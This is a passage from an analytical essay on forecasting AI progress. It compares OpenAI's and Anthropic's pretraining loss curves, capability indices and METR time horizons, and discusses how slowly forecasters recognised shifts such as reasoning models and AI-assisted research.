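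| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Claude's lower loss on code (0.237, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) may not reflect better prediction, because the companies used different code and repetitive code is much easier to predict. They may also divide it into tokens differently. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese news site, reports that only the slopes are comparable. Even the slopes are hard to compare, because a drop of 0.02 is about 8% of Anthropic's loss in April 2026 but only about 2% of OpenAI's loss during the flat years, and nobody can convert either into a share of reducible loss without knowing each company's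 loss floor. It is safer to compare how much each company's decline changed relative to its own past.

On that basis, Anthropic's acceleration is much weaker. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, its loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the best released model, it fell by 0.013, or 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 came out in September and 0.022 a year if it came out in November. With the November internal model as the endpoint, the rate is 0.043 a year, about twice the rate before Mythos Preview. The released models therefore show a modest acceleration at most. The stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, and METR left unreleased models out of its fit for OpenAI.

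Releases can also lag behind internal progress. Anthropic's internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, and its released models did not reach that level until Fable 5.2, one to three months later. The gap of 0.012 between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model is almost as large as the drop in loss from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested that part of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This contrast favours gw's explanation, a backlog at one company. If AI help or some widely shared discovery had been the main cause, Anthropic should have had a similar acceleration, unless OpenAI made much better use of it. The contrast also means that forecasters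 should not treat the sevenfold figure as an industry-wide rate.

The comparison is also some evidence that the fall in loss is not purely a measurement artefact, because two companies with different codebases both report lower losses in 2026 than in earlier years. But a shift towards training on more source code could have affected both companies' losses.

Anthropic's next few data points may be misleading for another reason. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay could make loss fall more slowly over time even if the scaling curve doesn't change.

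### The missing plot

Neither company has published a plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka asked for on the day OpenAI's data came out. Such a plot would show whether the models of 2026 lie on the curve through the earlier ones. If they do, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie below it on a curve with the same slope, better methods or data have lowered the loss at a given amount of compute without changing the return on the next tenfold increase. If their curve is steeper, further compute will lower the loss by more than the old curve predicts.

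The only public information about the compute behind the 2026 models concerns Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan adds that methods have improved so fast that training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's capability than loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run.

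This suggests that much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods and data rather than ever larger runs. If so, a scaling curve fitted to its 2024 models would have predicted too high a loss for 2026. But an upper limit that applies to most of the models is not enough to calculate a slope, and a developer can also spend a lot of compute on the experiments that produce better methods. OpenAI has given no comparable information, so its 2026 decline in loss could still be due mostly to larger runs.

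A useful plot would need several models from each generation of methods, trained with different amounts of compute. With only one model per generation, compute and methods would change together, and readers could not separate their effects. Developers have such data from the smaller runs they use to plan large ones. The number of unique tokens and the share of code in each run would also help show whether a shortage of text had held back the earlier models.

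Without this information, the forecast depends heavily on which past rate the forecaster chooses. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.70, which is 0.061 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. Released OpenAI models would take about five months to make up that difference at the rate METR measured after February 2026, eleven months at the average rate since GPT-4.5, and almost three years at the rate METR measured before the break.

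## Capability trends during the move to reinforcement learning and inference compute

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Over the same period, its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 to 153, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who predicted capability from loss alone would have expected almost no progress. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's gains in those years to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

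The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

### Three measures out of four

In April 2026, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures: the ECI, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. It did not find one in the fourth, an index it built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

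To put models that took different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together links an old, easy test to a new, hard one, provided that some models took both.

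Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, predicted the rest, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. On the three measures that sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

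Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test shows that progress became faster but not whether it is still speeding up. The result also depends on the index's scale, because steady progress will look like acceleration if a point at the top represents a smaller advance than a point at the bottom.

A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML V2. On that benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in RL. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate break in the trend.

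The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A forecaster interested in, say, the quality of legal advice should give the faster trend less weight than one interested in software.

### Dating the break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even its latest date is too early for reasoning models to be the cause.

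The mismatch probably arises because the method forces the two lines to meet, whereas reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope. The fitted line has to bend too soon to reach the higher level without a jump. In Epoch AI's later data, the separate trend for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the other trend in September 2024 and rises about 7.8 points a year faster. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a connected fit could put the break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

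The evidence for a break is reasonably good. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records, two lines fit better than one about 80% of the time on the stricter of its two criteria. The size of the break is less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. The last record in that fit dates from June. Extending the trend line gives a score of 167.9 for 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for that model, at the top of the 90% prediction interval. In mid-August, the record had been two points below the line. The trend has therefore predicted scores fairly well over a few months, with errors in both directions, and it has not yet slowed.

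### Time horizons

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a falling curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

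METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it in November.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
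| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The growth rate of METR's time horizons increased, as the ECI's did. But the November estimate of their doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because a change of method can shift the estimate by about as much. The January update, which used new tasks, new testing software and fewer models, cut METR's estimate for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The time horizons therefore confirm the acceleration in 2024 but don't clearly show another change in 2026.

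METR's estimates of the time horizon's level are less reliable than its estimates of the horizon's growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

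METR also ran out of hard tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Using newer, harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

### Two models with the same loss

GPT-4o and o3 show that capability can rise substantially with almost no change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's figures put their pretraining losses at 0.904 and 0.902. In Epoch AI's September data, their ECI scores are 128.8 and 147.1, slightly closer together than the scores Lorica compared. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 5 minutes and o3 had one of about two hours, a 24-fold difference.

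According to Techkoll, Kaplan concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale RL brought large gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. This is partly a result of how loss is measured, since developers measure it before RL begins. The size of the gain it misses is still informative, because eighteen ECI points is more than a year of progress at the current rate.

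A forecaster who tracked training compute instead of loss would also have been wrong. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 broke a pattern in which each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 very likely used less than even GPT-4.5, which was released a little over five months earlier, yet it scored 12 points higher on the ECI.

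Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Then they found that a model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on later training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

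OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But RL on a larger model takes more time and compute, and so do the experiments needed to make it work. RL also needs training tasks that OpenAI may not have had. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. Although the final training run shrank, the company's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

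Scaling RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a small part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the total, but the next tenfold increase adds 82%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months. In September 2025, it expected that pace to last not much more than a year and predicted a return to larger training runs afterwards. OpenAI's loss started falling again in 2026, which fits that prediction, but the company has not published the compute behind it.

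The case also shows a weakness in measuring input by the largest training runs. The compute used in those runs grew fivefold a year, while most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The compute trend was accurate, but it was based on different models from those at the top of the capability trend.

### How much of the gain came from inference

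A reasoning model such as o3 uses more inference compute for each answer. Toby Ord argues that most of the recent gains came from this extra compute, and that a smaller share came from RL making each token more useful. This matters for forecasts because a developer pays for RL once, but someone has to pay for inference with every answer. Spending per answer stops growing when a longer answer costs more than it is worth.

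It is hard to divide capability gains between RL and inference compute because the two work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 20% of a set of problems with short answers and 30% with long ones before RL, and 30% with short answers and 70% with long ones after it. The total gain is 50 percentage points. If RL is added first, it accounts for 10 points and the longer answers for 40, but if the answers are lengthened first, the split is reversed. The same results therefore support "mostly inference" and "mostly RL" equally well, because 30 of the 50 points appear only when RL and long answers are combined.

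Costs per task can rise because the tasks have become longer, so rising costs don't settle the dispute either. If one model handles tasks that take a person five minutes and its successor handles tasks that take two hours, the successor could use 24 times as many tokens per task without using any more per hour of human work. A better measure is what an AI system costs relative to a person doing the same job. As long as that ratio stays well below 100%, there is room to spend more on inference. If it started at 1% and rose tenfold a year, it would reach 100% in two years.

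It would help forecasters to know how fast capability would grow if spending per answer stopped rising. Estimating this requires scores for old and new models at the same token budgets. If newer models score higher at every budget, progress would continue under a spending limit, but the trend depends on continued growth in spending if they are better only at budgets that older models could not use. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to discount long extrapolations of the ECI and of time horizons, even though we can't use it to calculate a single percentage for inference's share of progress.

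### A break in loss without a matching break in capability

In 2026 loss began to fall faster without a matching change in capability, the reverse of the earlier divergence. Cotra and Denain's fit shows OpenAI's loss falling about seven times as fast from February. But Techkoll reports that METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, in a note of 5 December, found no break in February in either the ECI or METR's own capability index (MCI).

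The METR note's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. On this view, a benchmark score depends on both the quality of the pretrained model and its ability to turn longer reasoning into better answers. Both indices let models use as many tokens as are useful, so models with more of this ability score higher. OpenAI greatly improved this ability while loss was flat, and the balance between it and pretrained quality then shifted. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that gets less review than its reports.

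The hypothesis easily explains the years when capability improved but loss did not, though 2026 is harder to explain. If pretraining began to contribute much more, overall capability growth should have sped up unless gains from token use slowed at about the same time. Those gains could have slowed if OpenAI moved researchers and computers from RL to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did. METR's idea can be tested by limiting OpenAI's models to a small, fixed number of output tokens. If the idea is right, their scores should stay fairly flat until late 2025 and then rise quickly.

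It is also possible that a drop in loss is now worth less on these benchmarks. The recent models give some support for this.

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 0.876 | 158.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | About 174 |

(The last score is approximate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models top the index, and Epoch AI found them roughly tied.)

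Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 8.8 points. At that rate, the drop of 0.115 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have brought a gain of 36 points. The actual gain was about 15, including whatever RL and inference added. GPT-4.5 probably had better post-training than GPT-4o, so the first rate may be too high. Either way, forecasters can't assume that the gain in capability per unit of loss stays constant from one generation to the next.

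OpenAI's best score rose by about 17 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by about 21 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6.2 Astra. Progress may have quickened somewhat, mostly with the models of autumn 2026, but the trend shows no break, and any speedup was far less than sevenfold.

### From loss to a test score

Even without RL, a model's loss does not fully determine its test score. Loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability of that answer, but the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. For example, on a multiple-choice question with four options, one model might give the correct option a probability of 0.30 and every other option less, so it chooses correctly. A second model might give the correct option 0.40 but a wrong option 0.45. The second model has a lower loss on the correct answer, at 0.92 compared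 with 1.20, yet it gets the question wrong.

Over thousands of questions such cases partly average out, so researchers can often fit a smooth curve from pretraining compute to the average score on a benchmark. They can predict loss from compute and then the score from loss, or fit the score to compute directly, which avoids adding the errors of two fits. Both methods work best when all the models share a training recipe and the smaller models already do better than chance. If every small model scores at chance, the scores contain almost no information about where improvement will begin.

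Small differences in error rate have a large effect on success at long tasks. If a task has n steps and a model makes a fatal mistake at each with probability e, it succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1% it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 0.5% it does so 61% of the time. It succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69 / e steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. On this simple model, a time horizon 24 times longer requires an error rate 24 times lower. RL can achieve that without changing the pretraining loss by teaching a model to notice and correct its mistakes, so that fewer of them are fatal.

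A forecast of loss is therefore most useful for comparing models that will go through the same later training. It supports the claim that the next pretrained model will be a better starting point than the last. With enough earlier models from the same recipe, forecasters can also use it to estimate a range for the average score on a familiar benchmark. It gives little basis for predicting when a particular ability will appear or how long a task the finished model will be able to complete.

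Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of practical usefulness. Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Forecasters who predict that a model will reach 180 on the ECI would still not know whether it could do such a job.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic

The move to reinforcement learning and inference compute is a plausible cause of the 2024 break in the capability trend. METR has found another break at Anthropic and attributes it mainly to AI systems doing AI research. If METR is right, research effort has become an input that grows as models become more capable.

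METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data on pretraining, RL, compute and unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

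Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to combine it.

Doubling the rate of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If methods supplied a share s of the old growth rate and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total rate. That is 3 times as fast if s is one half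 and 2.5 times as fast if s is two thirds.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't speed up, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises it to perhaps 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which is close to her estimate. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and her result depends heavily on the assumption that work and compute matter equally.

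The data on public models alone would also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. METR's data on internal models are evidence against this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the internal data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit quite well. Part of the apparent doubling in pace may therefore be a one-time gain from model size, and a forecaster who extends the full slope would treat that gain as if it recurred every year.

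The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread. He or she points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The industry trend broke in 2024 because OpenAI was setting most of the records. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's could just be the effect of large-scale RL for reasoning, a year later than OpenAI's.

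The ECI data bear out the difference in timing.

| Developer | Models compared | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus (July 2023 to February 2024) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second version (to October 2024) | 12 |
| Anthropic | To Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | To Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to May 2024) | 2 |
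| OpenAI | To GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17 |
| OpenAI | To GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |

These rates depend on pairs of models whose scores are uncertain by several points, and OpenAI's first rate is low partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out. Still, Anthropic's trend shows no break in 2024, and OpenAI's shows none between August 2025 and April 2026. If AI help with research were the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress, OpenAI should have sped up too, since it also had strong coding agents.

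But nostalgebraist's explanation also has a gap. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the company's pace changed, so the explanation works only if Anthropic kept RL small for most of that year. METR saw Anthropic's RL compute and could have checked this, but the public cannot. METR's conclusion deserves some extra weight for that access, though less than if the evidence were public.

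The choice of explanation matters little for forecasts of the next few months but a lot for later ones. Anthropic's score rose about 24 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. If large-scale RL raised the slope once, the score rises at the same rate from 174 to about 198 by November 2027. If AI help with research keeps raising the slope, and the rate doubles again over that year, the score reaches about 210. That 12-point difference is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

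## When forecasters noticed the changes

The slope of the capability trend changed in 2024, but forecasters needed more than a year to confirm it. Until they confirm such a change, they keep extrapolating the old trend, so their errors grow with the delay.

The table dates five changes. The last column is a judgement, since nobody records when a field changes its mind.

| Change | Began | First public warning | First public measurement | Widely accepted |
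|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text runs short | Not yet visible from outside | July 2022 | November 2022, an estimate of the stock | December 2024 |
| Inference compute replaces training compute | September 2024, with o1 | April 2021, in a board game | July 2023 | Early 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining stalls | After March 2023 | November 2024 | November 2026 | Early 2025 |
| Capabilities improve faster | 2024 | March 2025 | December 2025 | Early 2026 |
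| OpenAI's loss falls again | February 2026 | Spring 2026 | November 2026 | Cause still disputed |

### Estimates of the text stock

Warnings about a shortage of text began four months after the Chinchilla paper, when nostalgebraist argued in a July 2022 blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, that training data would soon become the bottleneck for language models. Nostalgebraist identified the right input but probably overstated how much a shortage would matter. As Epoch AI points out, the post relied on the constants that the Chinchilla team had published, and the later refit suggests that those constants exaggerate the effect of a shortage.

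That November, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that training sets would use up the stock of high-quality text around 2024, with 90% intervals that ended in 2025. Low-quality text would last until 2032 if datasets kept growing as before, or until 2040 if they grew in line with projected compute.

Epoch AI's team called its own assumptions unrealistic because they allowed for no major gains in data efficiency. A poll of some of the staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of compute by 2040 at 20%. The team therefore expected high-quality text to run out within two years, but thought it fairly unlikely that this would slow scaling much over the next eighteen years. Repeating only the two-year estimate made the forecast sound much gloomier than it was.

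In *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues moved the date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They started from an estimated 250 billion pages in Google's index, each with about 7,000 bytes of text, and counted four bytes to a token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. (Their median, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion.) They assumed that 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to train on and that repeating it can make it worth up to five times as much. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

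The 2022 forecast predicted demand correctly but underestimated the supply. The team estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and the largest training sets reached about that size in 2024. But two findings from 2023 had increased the amount of usable text. Carefully filtered web pages worked better than collections of books and scientific papers, which made about five times as much text usable. Models could also train on the same text several times, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five.

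Altogether, the estimate of the stock rose about thirtyfold, but the projected date of exhaustion moved by only four years. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate 10 trillion tokens become 300 trillion in 3.9 years. Raising the stock from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens delays the date by 2.6 years. Hubbert's date for peak oil changed little with the size of the stock for a similar reason. An estimate of the stock can therefore be very wrong even when the date of exhaustion is off by only a few years.

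The correction for repetition may be too generous for frontier models, because Qin and colleagues found that large models gain little from repeated text. Without the correction, the date would be roughly one to two years earlier.

It is hard to say whether the 2024 forecast is coming true, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. That is somewhat ahead of the projected growth but far below 300 trillion. Training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, so the slowdown that the 2022 team gave a 20% chance has not yet appeared.

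### Early work on inference compute

The idea that developers could substitute inference for training appeared more than three years before o1. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Each network chose its moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, and Jones varied the tree's size from 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

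Jared Kaplan had suggested this experiment, which was a small addition to a paper about something else. Jones had thought of inference compute as much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought this was because search during a game has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

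A forecaster in 2021 had little reason to apply a result from Hex to language models. Forecasters had more reason to do so after Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* in 2023, fourteen months before o1. They studied five techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. A typical technique could cut training compute by a factor of ten in exchange for somewhat more than ten times the inference compute, and combinations could cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They also thought developers were running language models with little inference compute, so more capable versions of the same models were possible at a higher price, which roughly describes o1.

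They were less successful in judging where substituting inference compute for training compute would matter. They estimated that for tasks with answers a computer can easily check, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of a thousand by using a million times more inference compute. Their examples were formal proofs and programs with automatic tests, and they did not expect many economically relevant tasks to be like these. But the acceleration of 2024 is now best documented in programming and mathematics.

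Their exchange rate has held up better. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares reasoning models on a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. MIRI considers this in line with the 2023 estimate. (Models with less training compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token, so the ratio in compute is probably lower than 14.)

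Both early studies estimated the rate at which one input could replace another, but not when developers would start making that trade. A forecaster who accepted all their estimates could have predicted that a shortage of training compute or text would do less harm than the scaling curves implied. To predict a break in 2024, the forecaster would also have needed to know that OpenAI was training a model to reason at length.

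### The claims that scaling was over

Press reports of trouble with pretraining came out in November 2024, twenty months after the release of GPT-4. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule.

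The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller model instead of selling it, according to *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024). Lee thought both accounts could be true. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but a dramatically better large one would have found buyers at a high price; OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for access to the strongest version of o1. Lee had also noticed the slowdown without inside information, because for about a year the leading companies had released impressive small models but no large one that was dramatically better than earlier models.

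Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave these doubts much more authority in December 2024. While he was the company's chief scientist, he had said the data situation was still quite good. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end".

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months later, and the widespread disappointment seemed to confirm that pretraining scaling had ended. But *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published later in 2025 by the news site Transformer, argues that it had only paused. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining scaling would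 resume once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

OpenAI's loss record supports parts of both accounts. Its pretraining had stalled, as the reporters suspected. But GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, so a larger model still predicted text better. A year after GPT-4.5's release, the company's loss began to fall quickly. Those who expected a pause were right about the direction, but their explanation is less secure, because loss began to fall well before 2027, the earliest date in You's forecast for a new run of 10^27 operations. Better methods may have produced much of the improvement that they expected from new data centres.

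Journalists who wrote about the death of scaling made the worse mistake of treating a stall in pretraining as a stall in AI. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the first press reports, and reasoning models were already improving faster than their predecessors. A forecaster who predicted slower progress because of the headlines would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

### Too few data points

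METR's first report on time horizons, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months as its main result. It added that progress might have been faster since 2024, but only about six models supported the steeper slope. Epoch AI found a faster trend in its capabilities index at the end of 2025, and METR's January 2026 update, which used more and longer tasks, confirmed the acceleration in time horizons. In April, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures.

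Some of this delay was unavoidable. If a new record-setting model appears about every ten weeks and scores scatter around the trend by two points (an assumed figure), a new slope estimated from three models has a standard error of 7.1 points a year. That is about the same as the increase in slope of 7.2 that Epoch AI eventually found. With five models, the standard error falls to 3.2, less than half the increase.

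Collecting five models takes about ten months from the first, which in this case would have taken until July 2025. Confirmation took about five months longer. METR spent part of that time building harder tasks, because the best models were nearing the limit of the old ones.

### Private data

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured the change in OpenAI's loss two days after the company published the figures, but the change had happened nine months earlier. Pachocki writes that deciding to publish took some thought because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. The same post contained the first direct evidence of the stall that had begun after GPT-4, so outsiders learned the size of the slowdown and of the recovery on the same day.

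There had been hints of the recovery. gw points to Greg Brockman's public remarks about the Spud model and adds that OpenAI's earlier failure to scale up pretraining was more or less common knowledge. A careful reader could have suspected in spring 2026 that OpenAI's loss was about to fall, but nobody outside the company could have estimated how far.

When one company discloses data, others seem more likely to follow. Kaplan, who notes that AI labs rarely share this kind of data, released Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI released its own. But as dprkay complains, the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic remains mostly private, and more data points won't help outsiders unless they can see them.

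### Reluctance to believe a break

Forecasters can miss a change even when they have the data. nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 is visible in the public capabilities index, without METR's private data. Yet the change seems to have attracted wide attention only after METR's report in November.

Outsiders can't easily tell reluctance from sensible caution. METR, for example, had good reason in March 2025 not to base its main result on six models. Scored forecasts are better evidence because the forecasters committed to numbers before they knew the answer.

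In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Their central forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 50% for 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. Inference compute explains some of the error. Minerva scored 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem, and reached 50.3% only by producing many answers and choosing the most common one.

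The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

In both cases the forecasters expected too little progress, as the energy experts in Meng and colleagues' study did. But both questions are about mathematics, and they are famous because the answers were surprising, so they can't show how often forecasters of AI are too cautious. For pretraining loss there are almost no forecasts to score. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale.

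### Breaks declared too early

The opposite mistake is to see a break that has not happened. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's release.

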